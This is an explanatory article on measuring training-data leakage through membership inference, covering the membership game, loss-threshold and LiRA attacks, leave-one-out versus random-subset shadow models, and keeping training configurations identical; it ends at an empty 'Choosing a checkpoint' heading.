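# Measuring training-data leakage by training identical models with and without each example

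## What leakage means and why a single model cannot show it

A machine-learning model learns from a collection of examples called the training set. For an image classifier, each example is a picture paired with its correct label. A training algorithm goes through the set many times and adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability it assigns to the correct labels. The finished model can retain traces of individual examples. Training-data leakage is the information about those examples that someone can recover by using the model.

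The most basic fact of this kind is membership, meaning whether a particular example was in the training set. Examples in the training set are called members, and all others are called non-members. Membership may reveal nothing important when a model is trained on data from the general population, but it matters a great deal when everyone in the training set has something in common. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten et al., 2026) mentions a model that uses routine blood tests to predict how well immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer. Anyone who establishes that a person's record was in that training set learns that the person has cancer.

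"Leakage" here means that information about the training data reaches whoever can query the model. In machine learning, the term is also commonly used for test questions that end up in the training data and inflate a model's test scores.

The model being tested for leakage is called the target model. Most measurements of leakage start from either its confidence on an example or its loss. A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to the correct label. The loss is the quantity that training reduces, usually the negative natural logarithm of that confidence. Confidences of 0.99, 0.5 and 0.02 give losses of about 0.01, 0.69 and 3.9, respectively.

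### A comparison between two trainings

*Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) counts as leakage only what a model reveals about its training examples beyond what it reveals about an arbitrary member of the same population. This excludes much of what a model reveals about a person. Suppose a medical model has learned a strong correlation between a visible trait and a genetic risk. Anyone who sees the trait can then infer the risk, but this isn't leakage, because the inference works equally well on people who never contributed data.

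Leakage is therefore a comparison between two models. Knolle and colleagues describe models A and B, which are identical except that only one was trained on a certain record. The record leaks to the extent that an observer can tell A from B. *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld and colleagues, 2026) puts the same idea in the notation of clinical trials. Y(1) is the score a model would give an example after training with it, and Y(0) is the score it would give after training without it. A score is any single number read from the model, such as the loss. The effect of including the example is Y(1) − Y(0).

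A single model gives only one of these two values. If the example was in the training set, Y(0) belongs to a model that nobody trained. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, identify this as the fundamental problem of causal inference. Similarly, doctors cannot observe how a patient who took a drug would have done over the same month without it. Clinical trials get around this by averaging over many patients, and Even and colleagues show that average effects over many examples can likewise be estimated when the training examples are chosen at random. A single model still cannot show the effect on one particular example.

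A model tester can run the training again with or without a given example. But training starts from random values and takes the examples in random order, so two runs on exactly the same data produce somewhat different models. The tester should therefore compare the distribution of models that training tends to produce with the example to the distribution it tends to produce without it. Azize and Basu (2024), in *How Much Does Each Datapoint Leak Your Privacy?*, define an example's leakage as how well the best possible guesser can tell these distributions apart, on a scale from 0, where they coincide, to 1, where they never overlap. Lesci and colleagues observe that, because the result averages over runs, it describes an architecture and training method, not a specific model that has already been deployed.

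### The membership game

Researchers turn the comparison into a guessing game. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, gave an early formal version, and Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, adapted it as follows:

1. A challenger draws a training set at random from a population of examples and trains a model on it.
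2. The challenger flips a fair coin. On heads, the challenger picks an example from the training set. On tails, the challenger draws a fresh example from the same population, one that is not in the training set.
3. The challenger hands the example and its correct label to an attacker.
4. The attacker may query the model, and may also draw more examples from the population. The attacker then guesses "member" or "non-member".
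5. The attacker wins if the guess matches the coin.

Members and non-members need to come from the same population. If the members were old photographs and the non-members new ones, an attacker could tell them apart by looking at the photographs, without using the model.

A membership inference attack is a procedure for making this guess. Most attacks compute a score and guess "member" when it passes a threshold. Suppose an attack is tested on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, and it flags 50 of the members and 10 of the non-members. Its true-positive rate (TPR), the share of members it flags, is 5%. Its false-positive rate (FPR), the share of non-members it flags, is 1%. Its balanced accuracy, the share of correct guesses when members and non-members are equally common, is 52%, because it classifies 50 members and 990 non-members correctly out of 2,000 examples. Yeom and colleagues called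 the difference between the TPR and the FPR, here 4 percentage points, the membership advantage. They also proved an upper limit on the advantage when training satisfies differential privacy, which bounds how much one example can change the distribution of trained models. If ε is the size of that bound, the advantage cannot exceed e^ε − 1, which is about 0.105, or 10.5 percentage points, when ε is 0.1.

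A stricter threshold lowers both rates. The AUC (the area under the curve of TPR plotted against FPR) summarises all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random member scores above a random non-member, so 0.5 is chance. If three members score 9, 6 and 4 and three non-members score 7, 3 and 2, the member scores higher in seven of the nine possible member and non-member pairs. The AUC is therefore 7/9, or 0.78.

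Carlini and colleagues argue that averages such as balanced accuracy and AUC are the wrong metrics to report, and they give a persuasive hypothetical example. One attack identifies a known 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else. Another is right 50.05% of the time on any given user. Both have the same balanced accuracy, but among 100,000 people the first identifies 100 with certainty and the second identifies none. Carlini and colleagues instead recommend reporting the TPR at a very low fixed FPR, such as 0.1%. Even a 1% FPR can be too high when members are rare. If only 1,000 of 100,000 candidates are members, an attack with a 5% TPR and a 1% FPR correctly flags 50 members and wrongly flags 990 non-members.

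Each round of the game uses a different example, so the attacker's win rate is an average over examples. Azize and Basu distinguish this from a fixed-record game, which uses the same example every round while the challenger builds a new dataset each time, with or without that example. Only the fixed-record game gives a win rate for an individual example. But it requires a new model every round, so testers usually train a single target model and query it about every example they have. Knolle and colleagues point out that this shortcut does not show how well the attack works on any individual record.

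### Why one model's loss misleads

The simplest attack, which Yeom and colleagues proposed, uses only the target model. Training lowers the loss on members, so the attacker guesses "member" when the loss is below some threshold. This takes almost no computation, and in their experiments it did nearly as well as the much more laborious attack of Shokri and colleagues.

Carlini and colleagues tested the loss threshold on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They trained an image classifier on 25,000 of the pictures and held out another 25,000 as non-members. They used the usual techniques against overfitting (doing much better on training examples than on new ones), and the model classified 92% of unseen pictures correctly. The loss threshold reached a balanced accuracy of about 60%, which looks like a modest but real leak.

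At a 0.1% FPR, however, the attack's TPR was 0%, and it did no better than chance at any FPR below 20%. Of the 1% of pictures with the lowest losses, which the attack ranked as most likely to be members, only 48% were members, slightly below chance. The 1% with the highest losses were all non-members, as the attack predicted. So the attack's 60% accuracy came largely from recognising non-members, which does not harm anyone's privacy.

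A single model's losses cannot show leakage because examples differ in difficulty. Suppose models have a loss of 0.01 on a plain photograph of a horse if they trained on it and 0.02 if they did not. On a strange photograph, of a horse seen from above in fog, their loss is 0.05 if they trained on it and 3.0 if they did not. A model that trained on the foggy photograph but not the plain one has a loss of 0.05 on the foggy one and 0.02 on the plain one. Any loss threshold that flags the foggy photograph as a training example also flags the plain one, and the attack ranks the plain one as more likely to be a training example.

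These figures are invented, but experiments show the same pattern. Carlini and colleagues trained 1,024 models on random subsets of CIFAR-10 and plotted the losses of individual pictures with and without training. Pictures varied in how high their loss was when left out and, separately, in how far training could lower it. In *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models*, Dodd, Shilov and colleagues (2025) studied a classifier for CINIC-10, a larger relative of CIFAR-10. The members that a strong attack detected most easily had low losses in this target model but high losses in models that had never trained on them. Training had lowered their losses to the level of the easy pictures, so the raw loss could not tell them apart.

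Difficulty varies within a class as well as between classes. Carlini and colleagues found that setting a separate threshold for each class, so that hard-to-distinguish dog breeds have a different threshold from trucks, did not improve detection at low FPRs. *Difficulty Calibration Across Time for Membership Inference in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that the problem extends beyond classifiers to models that generate images by removing noise step by step, where an easy non-member often has a lower loss than a difficult member.

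The attacker needs a baseline for each example. Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019) derived this from probability theory in *White-box vs Black-box*. Under their assumptions about training, the best attack compares an example's loss in the target model with its typical loss in models that have not seen it. The gap is about zero for the plain horse and almost 3 for the foggy one. Rita, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors*, ask whether the loss is "surprisingly low *for that particular sample*". The target model's loss alone cannot answer this, because it does not show what loss is typical for models that have not seen the example.

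A single model can still be used to estimate how exposed its training set is overall. Dodd and colleagues did this fairly well using the shapes of the model's loss distributions on training and test data. Across ten image-classifier architectures and four datasets, their estimate of a strong attack's true-positive rate at a 0.1% false-positive rate was typically off by about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer can learn from such an estimate that some examples are exposed, but not which ones.

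### Where the method came from

Researchers were testing for one person's presence in pooled data before they applied the idea to neural networks. In *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008) tested whether a given person's DNA was in a mixture from many people. At hundreds of thousands of positions in the genome where people commonly differ, they measured how far the person's genotype was from the frequency in a reference population, then subtracted its distance from the frequency in the mixture. For example, if a person carries two copies of a variant (a frequency of 1), and the variant's frequency is 0.300 in the reference population and 0.302 in the mixture, the result is 0.700 − 0.698 = 0.002. A single shift of this size is too small to show anything by itself, but by adding up the shifts across the whole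 genome, they could detect people who had contributed less than 0.1% of the DNA. The finding also implied that the summary frequencies published by genetic studies can reveal who took part. The reference population served the same purpose as the per-example baseline does for a model.

Shokri and colleagues brought the question to machine learning with shadow models, which a tester trains on known data to learn how a model's outputs differ between members and non-members. Their targets included models built through Google's and Amazon's commercial training services, whose inner workings they could not see. They trained between 10 and 100 shadow models per dataset on data that did not overlap with the target's, using the same service where possible. They queried each shadow model on its own training examples and on an equal number of others, labelled the outputs "in" or "out", and trained a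 classifier for each class to tell the two apart. On models of shoppers' purchasing styles trained on 10,000 records, the attack had a median accuracy of 94% against Google's service and 74% against Amazon's, compared with 50% for guessing.

Those shadow models supplied a picture of how members of a class look in general, and still no baseline for the individual example. The missing piece came from research on memorization, where Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, trained thousands of models on random subsets of one dataset, so that every example had some models that included it and others that did not. Carlini and colleagues combined the two in the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), which uses shadow models to judge each example against its own record. They then ran it beside the older attacks on the same data, including CIFAR-100, a version of the picture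 set with 100 classes:

| Attack | CIFAR-10: balanced accuracy | CIFAR-10: TPR at 0.1% FPR | CIFAR-100: balanced accuracy | CIFAR-100: TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold (Yeom and colleagues) | 59.4% | 0.0% | 78.0% | 0.0% |
| Shadow models, one classifier per class (Shokri and colleagues) | 59.6% | 0.3% | 74.5% | 1.6% |
| LiRA (Carlini and colleagues) | 63.8% | 8.4% | 82.6% | 27.6% |

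The per-example baseline improves balanced accuracy over the loss threshold by only four or five percentage points. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, however, it finds more than a quarter of the members of the CIFAR-100 training set, while the loss threshold finds none.

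## Deciding what to leave out: one example at a time or random halves

LiRA tests each example using IN models, which were trained on it, and OUT models, which were not. A tester can produce these models by leave-one-out or subset sampling. Leave-one-out removes a single example and retrains on everything else. Subset sampling trains every model on a random part of the dataset, so each model is an IN model for some examples and an OUT model for the rest. For a large dataset, subset sampling takes thousands of times less compute, but it measures a slightly different effect.

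### The leave-one-out score

Feldman and Zhang define how strongly a training algorithm memorizes the label of example i in a dataset S:

memorization of i = P(correct label for i after training on S) − P(correct label for i after training on S without i)

The probabilities are over repeated training runs. If 99 of 100 models predict a picture's label after training on it, and 30 of 100 do so after training on everything else, the score is 0.99 − 0.30 = 0.69. An ordinary photograph of a horse scores close to 0, because models can learn to label it from the other horses in the dataset. A photograph of a horse labeled "truck" can score close to 1, because nothing else in the dataset would teach a model to give it that label.

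The memorization score is also the membership advantage, on that example, of an attacker who guesses "member" whenever the model labels the example correctly. This is because the attack's true-positive rate is the first probability in the formula and its false-positive rate is the second. Choi, Tople and colleagues (2023), in *Why Train More?*, analyse a game in which the attacker knows the rest of the dataset, and conclude that this attacker can always identify membership when the score is 1. That is a lot for an attacker to know, but they point out that an auditor checking whether a company has deleted a record may well know both the dataset and the record. A score of 0 does not rule out leakage, because training may raise a model's confidence in the correct label from 0.6 to 0.99, which an attacker can detect, without changing the label.

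Leave-one-out requires a very large number of models. Suppose a tester has 50,000 examples and wants 100 IN runs and 100 OUT runs for each. The same 100 IN models work for every example, since they all train on the full dataset, but each example needs its own 100 OUT models, or 5 million in total. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) used heavily optimised code and a machine with eight graphics processors to train 40,000 small classifiers a day, each on half of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures. Even at that rate, 5 million models would take 125 days, and leave-one-out models would take longer because each trains on nearly twice as many pictures.

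Using fewer runs per example does not solve the problem, because the randomness of training then hides most effects. Feldman and Zhang mention an earlier, failed attempt to find single training examples that affect single test examples in MNIST, a simple collection of handwritten digits. They later found 35 such pairs by sampling subsets.

### Feldman and Zhang's subset estimator

Subset sampling begins with a pool, the full dataset from which every model's training set comes. The procedure has three steps:

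1. Draw T random subsets of the pool, each containing the same fraction p of its examples (the sampling fraction).
2. Train one model on each subset with the same training algorithm.
3. For each example, take the share of its IN models that label it correctly and subtract the share of its OUT models that do.

Random halves require fewer models because the third step uses every model for every example. With 200 models trained on random halves, each of the 50,000 examples has about 100 IN models and 100 OUT models. Leave-one-out needs 5 million models to provide as many. At the training speed of Ilyas and colleagues, 200 models take about seven minutes to train.

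Feldman and Zhang trained each model on a subset containing 70% of the pool. They trained 4,000 models each for MNIST and CIFAR-100, and 2,000 for ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. Each CIFAR-100 picture therefore had about 2,800 IN models and 1,200 OUT models.

Memorization was common. About 32% of ImageNet's training pictures scored 0.3 or more, and 18,099 of the 50,000 in CIFAR-100 scored above 0.25. The pictures with scores near 1 were a mix of unusual, ambiguous and mislabelled ones. The memorized pictures were still useful as a group, since removing that 32% of ImageNet lowered accuracy on new pictures by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 for removing the same number of random pictures.

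The same models can also be used to measure how much a training picture influences a test picture. In the third step, the tester checks the label of the test picture instead of the training picture. In CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in which a memorized training picture raised the chance of a correct label on a test picture of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. The pairs involved 888 test pictures, and 774 of these depended that strongly on only one training picture. When Feldman and Zhang removed the training pictures in these pairs and retrained, accuracy on the affected test pictures fell from 72% to 45%. They conclude that a model needs to memorize rare examples to do well on rare cases, so methods that suppress memorization will reduce accuracy most on under-represented groups.

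An example is left out only if no layer of the network trains on it. In one experiment, they trained a network once on all of CIFAR-100 and then, to save time, retrained only its last layer on each subset. This was 720 times faster, but it found 38 pictures with scores above 0.25 instead of 18,099. The earlier layers had already trained on every picture, so none of these networks was an OUT model for any picture.

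### Balanced assignment

If chance alone decides which models train on which examples, some examples get more IN models than others. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, flipped a separate fair coin for every combination of example and model. They trained 1,000 models, so the number of IN models for a typical example was within about 16 of the expected 500, and the imbalance hardly mattered. With only six models, an example would have a 1 in 32 chance of landing in all six training sets or in none, which would leave nothing to compare. In a pool of 50,000, that would happen to about 1,560 examples.

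Carlini and colleagues avoid this by placing each example in exactly half of the training sets. They trained 256 shadow models for most datasets, giving every example 128 IN models and 128 OUT models, and 64 for ImageNet, giving 32 of each. Here is a balanced assignment of four examples to six models:

| Example | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Model 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
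| A | IN | IN | IN | OUT | OUT | OUT |
| B | IN | OUT | OUT | IN | IN | OUT |
| C | OUT | IN | OUT | IN | OUT | IN |
| D | OUT | OUT | IN | OUT | IN | IN |

Each example is used to train three of the six models and left out of the other three, and each model trains on two examples. Suppose models 1, 2 and 3, which trained on example A, all label it correctly, and only model 5 does among the other three. The estimate for A is 3/3 − 1/3 = 0.67. For example D, the tester uses the same six models but compares 3, 5 and 6, which trained on D, with 1, 2 and 4, which didn't.

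An easy way to build such a table for a large pool is to shuffle it, split it in half and train one model on each half. Models 1 and 6 in the table are such a pair, as are 2 and 5, and 3 and 4. A hundred shuffles give 200 models. Their training sets are all the same size, and each example is in exactly 100 of them.

When all training sets are the same size, an example's IN models train on one fewer of the other examples than its OUT models do. This distortion is serious in the table, where A's IN models train on one other example and its OUT models train on two. It is negligible in a pool of thousands, and Feldman and Zhang ignore it in their implementation.

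### What fraction of the pool to train on

The noise in an estimate depends on how the models divide between IN and OUT. Let s be the standard deviation of an example's score from one model to the next, and suppose for now that it is the same for IN and OUT models. With T models and a sampling fraction p, an example has pT IN models and (1 − p)T OUT models. The average of k independent scores has variance s²/k, and the variances of two independent averages add when one is subtracted from the other. So:

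variance of the IN–OUT difference = s²/(pT) + s²/((1 − p)T) = s²/(p(1 − p)T)

The product p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5, so random halves give the least noise. The standard error is the square root of the variance. With T = 200 and s = 1:

| Sampling fraction | IN models | OUT models | Standard error | Models needed to match random halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 0.141 | 200 |
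| 0.7 | 140 | 60 | 0.154 | about 238 |
| 0.9 | 180 | 20 | 0.236 | about 556 |

A fraction of 0.7 increases the variance only slightly. At 0.9, the 20 OUT models contribute nine-tenths of the variance, which the 180 IN models cannot offset. At 0.1, the few IN models cause the same problem. Feldman and Zhang prove an upper bound on their estimator's error that contains the same two terms, plus a small amount to account for the chance that an example has very few models on one side.

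The assumption of equal spread often fails. A network trained on a picture nearly always labels it correctly, so for this score the IN models hardly vary and most of the noise comes from the OUT models. In general, the variance is smallest when p = s_in/(s_in + s_out), where s_in and s_out are the standard deviations of the IN and OUT scores. If s_out is twice s_in, the best p is one third.

Testers usually care about a model trained on all the data, and training on a larger fraction of it produces models closer to that one. Feldman and Zhang trained CIFAR-100 networks that classified about 76% of new pictures correctly when trained on the whole pool and 72% when trained on 70% of it. They chose 70% as a rough compromise between staying close to the full dataset and having enough OUT models.

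The right fraction also depends on the purpose. Ilyas and colleagues wanted to predict a network's output on a given picture from the list of pictures it was trained on. They trained CIFAR-10 models at four sampling fractions: 1.5 million at 10%, 750,000 at 20%, 300,000 at 50% and 600,000 at 75%. No fraction was the most useful in every application. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one half is common in leakage tests and is the setting in the Privacy Meter auditing library. It also shows that drawing large subsets from one shared pool makes leakage look greater than it is.

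### This dataset or an average dataset

Leave-one-out measures an example's effect in one exact dataset, while subset sampling measures its average effect over many random datasets, each smaller than the pool. The results can differ because an example's effect depends on what else is in the data. Suppose the pool contains three similar photographs of an okapi. Removing one from the full dataset changes little because the other two remain. But a random half leaves out both of the others about a quarter of the time, and then the first photograph may be the only okapi in the training data.

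Guépin, Krco and colleagues (2024) tested how much this choice matters in *Lost in the Averages*. In their "specific" setup, they trained half of the models on one fixed dataset and the other half on the same dataset with the target record swapped for another. Otherwise, only the choice of replacement and the random starting values varied. In their "average" setup, they trained each model on a new random dataset of the same size, and half of these datasets included the target. They called a record high-risk if an attack on it reached an AUC above 0.8.

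For image classifiers trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, the average setup missed 40% of the pictures that were high-risk in the specific setup. It missed 67% when high risk was instead defined as a true-positive rate above 60% at a 10% false-positive rate. When risk was measured by AUC, the miss rates were higher for software that produces synthetic versions of personal records. With one such generator, Synthpop, trained on 1,000 census records, the average setup missed 94% of the high-risk records.

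These miss rates make the average setup look worse than it is, because they count errors in only one direction. Guépin and colleagues' analysis suggests that the average risk is the mean of the specific risks over many datasets. If so, some records must be safer in the actual dataset than they are on average, and the miss rate doesn't count them. A record that crosses a high threshold in one dataset will also tend to have a lower average score across datasets. For the CIFAR-10 pictures, the correlation between the two AUC estimates was 0.88. Random subsets are therefore a good way to rank examples, but a low estimate does not prove that a given example is safe in the model about to be released.

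Guépin and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew everything about the training data except whether it included the target. Against Synthpop, this knowledge raised the attack's mean AUC from 0.60 to 0.79 in the specific setup. In the average setup, an attacker who knew all of the random datasets reached only 0.64. An audit that averages over datasets can therefore miss most of what a well-informed attacker gains.

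A tester can combine the two designs by training 200 models on random halves to rank the whole pool, then running leave-one-out on the top 20 examples. The leave-one-out step requires 2,100 more models, 100 trained on the full dataset and 100 trained without each of the 20 examples. Its results apply to the exact dataset, though this approach will miss an example that is exposed only in the full dataset and not in most random halves.

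### Calculating the change without retraining

In *Leave-One-Out Distinguishability in Machine Learning*, Ye, Borovykh and colleagues (2023) still ask about an exact dataset, but they calculate the answer instead of retraining models. They define leave-one-out distinguishability as the statistical distance between the distribution of predictions from models trained with an example and the distribution from models trained without it.

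To calculate them, Ye and colleagues treat the network as a Gaussian process. This is a mathematical model that gives the prediction for each input a bell curve and specifies how the predictions for similar inputs vary together. The outputs of a randomly initialised network approach a Gaussian process as its layers become very wide, and the architecture determines the kernel K, a formula for how similar two inputs are. For training data D with labels y, the prediction at an input Q then has:

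mean = K_QD (K_DD + σ²I)⁻¹ y

variance = K_QQ − K_QD (K_DD + σ²I)⁻¹ K_DQ

K_QD holds the similarities between Q and the training examples, K_DD holds the similarities among the training examples, σ² is the assumed noise in the labels, and I is the identity matrix. The tester works out both formulas twice, with and without the example, and compares the two bell curves. Ye and colleagues mostly use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard distance that is 0 when two distributions are identical. For a single query, it is:

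KL = ½ [r − 1 − ln r + (difference in means)² / (variance with the example)]

Here r is the variance without the example divided by the variance with it.

As a toy case, suppose the query is the example itself, with a label of 1, a similarity of 1 to itself and label noise of 0.1. If there is no other training data, training on the example moves the mean from 0 to 0.91 and cuts the variance from 1 to 0.091, giving a KL divergence of about 8.3. If the data already contain an exact copy, adding the example moves the mean only from 0.91 to 0.95 and the variance from 0.091 to 0.048. The divergence is then only about 0.15, because the copy had already produced nearly all of the change.

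The variance matters because comparing only the means can miss leakage. If training on an example left the mean prediction unchanged but cut its variance to a quarter, the difference in means would be 0 and the KL divergence about 0.81. An attacker could use the change in variance. Ye and colleagues found examples with a small difference in means and a high attack AUC, and the KL divergence tracked attack success much better than the difference in means did. The memorization score is also a difference in means, so it can miss the same leakage.

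In tests on fully connected networks that separated cars from planes in CIFAR-10, the calculated change in the mean prediction matched the change after real leave-one-out retraining better than two established shortcuts did. Membership attacks on the Gaussian-process models succeeded on largely the same examples as attacks on the trained networks. Retraining took 100 hours of GPU time, and the calculation took 40 minutes.

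This is good evidence for small, simple networks, but not for much beyond them. The theory describes very wide networks at the start of training. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that trained networks generally perform differently from the matching Gaussian process, but they expect the properties of one to carry over at least partly to the other. The calculation is most useful for questions that would take too many retrainings to answer directly, such as which query reveals the most about a missing example. In their tests, the most revealing query was usually the example itself or something very close to it.

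### Records, people and near-duplicates

A single row of the dataset, the unit left out so far, is often the wrong unit. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether its model reveals that a patient took part in a study, and the patient contributed ten scans. If the tester assigns scans to random halves independently, a model has a 1 in 1,024 chance of training on none of the ten. Almost every OUT model for one scan will therefore have trained on other scans of the same patient. The comparison then measures how much one scan adds to the patient's other scans in the training set, which may be very little even if the patient is easy to detect.

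The remedy is to make one random draw per patient and apply it to all of that patient's scans. In general, the unit should be everything that would be missing if the person had never contributed. For text, that could be a passage, a document or all of an author's work. Grouping requires no extra models, and balanced assignment works the same way with groups as with single examples.

Near-duplicates cause the same problem, but the tester has no label to identify them. Meeus and colleagues measured the effect by fine-tuning a language model of 1.3 billion parameters on questions and answers. Their pool had 1,000 unique records and 100 groups of five. Each group contained one real record and four copies, each with a single word or word fragment replaced at random. They included or excluded each record by a separate coin flip. For each record, they computed how much lower the loss was in IN models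 than in OUT models, which researchers call counterfactual memorization when the data is text.

The average drop in loss was 1.41 for unique records and 0.50 for records with near-duplicates, so the duplicated records leaked about a third as much by this measure. But when Meeus and colleagues trained a model on the whole pool and gave it the questions, its answers were much closer to the originals for the duplicated records. Those answers had an average BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference text on a scale from 0 to 1, of 0.36, compared with 0.07 for unique records.

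A model that trained on five versions of an answer should reproduce it better than one that saw it once. The estimate is still low because an OUT model for one version had, on average, trained on two of the other four, and only one OUT model in 16 had trained on none of them. The estimate correctly measures whether the model reveals that this exact version was in the data. But someone who wants to keep the content private needs to know what happens when all five versions are missing.

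Real datasets contain such groups too. Meeus and colleagues trained 1,000 image classifiers on random subsets of 20,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. For one picture, training on a near-duplicate lowered the loss by 0.6681, and training on the picture itself lowered it by 0.6680. Feldman and Zhang similarly found that when a training picture's influence on a test picture was above 0.4, the two were nearly always near-duplicates or photographs taken together, especially in CIFAR-100.

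These findings suggest that a tester can find the groups by training models on random halves of the individual records, computing every record's influence on every other, and looking for records influenced almost as much by another record as by themselves. In the language-model experiment, the largest influence on a record was on average nine times the second largest for unique records, but only 1.3 times for records with near-duplicates. This search needs no extra training, but estimating a group's leakage does. Among 200 models trained on random halves, only about six would have been trained without any record from a given group of five, so the tester has to draw new subsets that keep each group together and train new models on them.

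## Keeping the training configuration identical

After drawing the subsets, the tester should train every model the same way. An example's IN and OUT models should differ systematically only in whether they trained on that example, because the effect of any other difference would count as leakage.

### Settings to fix

The configuration is everything the developer decides about training apart from the data. It includes the architecture (the arrangement of the network's layers), the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the network's internal numbers after each batch of examples), the learning rate (the size of those adjustments), and the schedule for changing that rate during training. It also includes the number of epochs (passes through the training set) and augmentation (random changes to pictures during training, such as mirroring or shifting them).

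Suppose that training on a certain picture has no effect on its score, but longer training does. The score averages 3 after 50 epochs and 4 after 100. If 80 of the picture's 100 IN models and 20 of its 100 OUT models ran for 100 epochs, and the rest ran for 50, the IN models average 3.8 and the OUT models 3.2. Training on the picture then appears to raise its score by 0.6, although the difference comes entirely from the length of training.

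Training configurations can easily differ in leave-one-out, because the developer may have trained the full-data model last year while the tester trains the OUT models now, with newer software. With random halves, each model is an IN model for half of the pool, so a stray difference between models cannot favour the IN side for every example, but it still adds noise. If each model were randomly assigned 50 or 100 epochs, the variance of the picture's scores would rise from 1 to 1.25, and the tester would need 250 models to get the precision that 200 would give without this variation.

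Subset size needs more care because it correlates with membership even when examples are assigned at random. Suppose half of the models train on 30% of the pool and the other half on 70%. Then 70% of an example's IN models come from the larger subsets, but only 30% of its OUT models do.

The configuration also affects how much leakage there is to measure. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) trained 256 classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10 in a standard way, then repeated the experiment with stronger measures against overfitting: more varied augmentation, switching off a random 10% of the network's units during training (dropout), and doubling the penalty on large weights (weight decay). Accuracy on new pictures barely changed, from 93.6% to 94.1%, but LiRA's true-positive rate at a 0.1% false-positive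 rate fell from 10.3% to 2.7%. A leakage estimate therefore applies to one configuration, and an experiment that mixed the two would not give a valid estimate for either.

### Randomness to vary

The target model's training used one random set of starting values, data order and augmentations, which an attacker normally does not know. So the shadow models' scores should vary for the same reasons that the target's score could have been different.

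Suppose a picture's OUT scores average 1.0, with standard deviations of 0.8 from the random draws and 0.6 from the choice of subset, which combine to 1.0. If a tester gives every model the same seed, the number that determines the random draws, the OUT scores might average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.6. A target that never trained on the picture and scores 2.2 would then look 3.3 standard deviations too high, which should happen in about one of every 2,300 non-member models. In the full distribution, 2.2 is only 1.2 standard deviations above the average, and about one non-member score in nine is that high.

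Each model needs its own random seed, so that it starts from different weights. If the developer fine-tunes a pretrained network, which has already learned from other data, the pretrained weights are part of the configuration and should be the same for every model. Only the new layers then start from random values.

| Item | Across models | What to log |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and any pretrained weights | Same | Code version, checksum of the weights file |
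| Optimizer, learning-rate schedule, batch size, weight decay, dropout rate | Same | Complete configuration file |
| Augmentation | Same rules, new random draws | Rules and their probabilities |
| Subset size and number of epochs | Same | Number of examples and of training steps |
| Data cleaning and scaling | Same | Code version and constants |
| Rule for choosing the final model | Same | Epoch chosen and validation results |
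| Software and hardware | Same if possible, otherwise assigned at random | Versions and device |
| Training subset | New for each model | Identifier of every member |
| Starting values and data order | New for each model | Seed |

Before training begins, the tester also needs to decide how to handle failed runs. If the hardware crashes, the tester can rerun the same subset. But if training breaks down because the learning rate is too high for some subsets, lowering it only for those subsets makes the configuration depend on which examples they contain.

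### When to tune, and on which data

Hyperparameters are the adjustable settings of the configuration, such as the learning rate and batch size. Developers usually tune them by trying many combinations, and the simplest approach for a tester is to tune once and use the best combination for every model. Tobaben, Ito and colleagues (2024) did this for fine-tuned image classifiers in *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning*. They trained on 70% of the data with 20 combinations, kept the one that was most accurate on the other 30%, and used it for all their shadow models.

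Tuning is best done on a separate sample from the same population. If the tester tunes on the pool, each example slightly influences every model, including the OUT models trained without it. That influence is the same for the IN and OUT models, so comparing them misses any leakage through the choice of settings.

The omission is probably small, since a few settings cannot carry much information about one example among thousands. Pradhan, Tobaben and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameters in Score-Based Membership Inference Attacks*, compared models tuned on their own training data with models tuned on separate data, and found no statistically significant difference in how well attacks worked. But they compared only models trained with differential privacy, which adds noise that could hide a small effect. They also mention an earlier demonstration, without differential privacy, in which the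 published hyperparameters themselves leaked information.

Pradhan and colleagues found that retuning for every subset greatly weakens the attack, though it may seem more faithful because a developer with different data might have chosen different settings. They fine-tuned pretrained networks on 50 or 100 pictures per class from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, then ran LiRA with shadow models that used the target's learning rate and batch size. When they instead gave each shadow model the settings that were most accurate for its subset, the average true-positive rate at a 0.1% false-positive rate fell by three quarters. Two settings can be about equally accurate overall and still produce very different scores for the same picture.

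An outside tester may not know the target's training settings, so Pradhan and colleagues developed a way to choose them from several candidates. They trained shadow models with each candidate and fitted a bell curve to each model's losses on its own training subset. They then fitted a bell curve to the target's losses on the same pictures and chose the candidate whose curves had the smallest average KL divergence from the target's. The resulting attack did about as well as one that used the target's actual settings, so a developer gains little privacy by keeping the settings secret.

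Matching also takes fewer training runs than retuning. For 128 shadow models and 20 trials per tuning, retuning every subset takes 2,560 runs. Matching takes 447, because 16 candidates, each tried on a single subset, were enough.

A tester inside the company already knows the training settings and should use them. Retuning makes sense when testing an automated system that retunes itself on every new dataset, because an example can then influence the choice of settings.

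### Choosing a checkpoint

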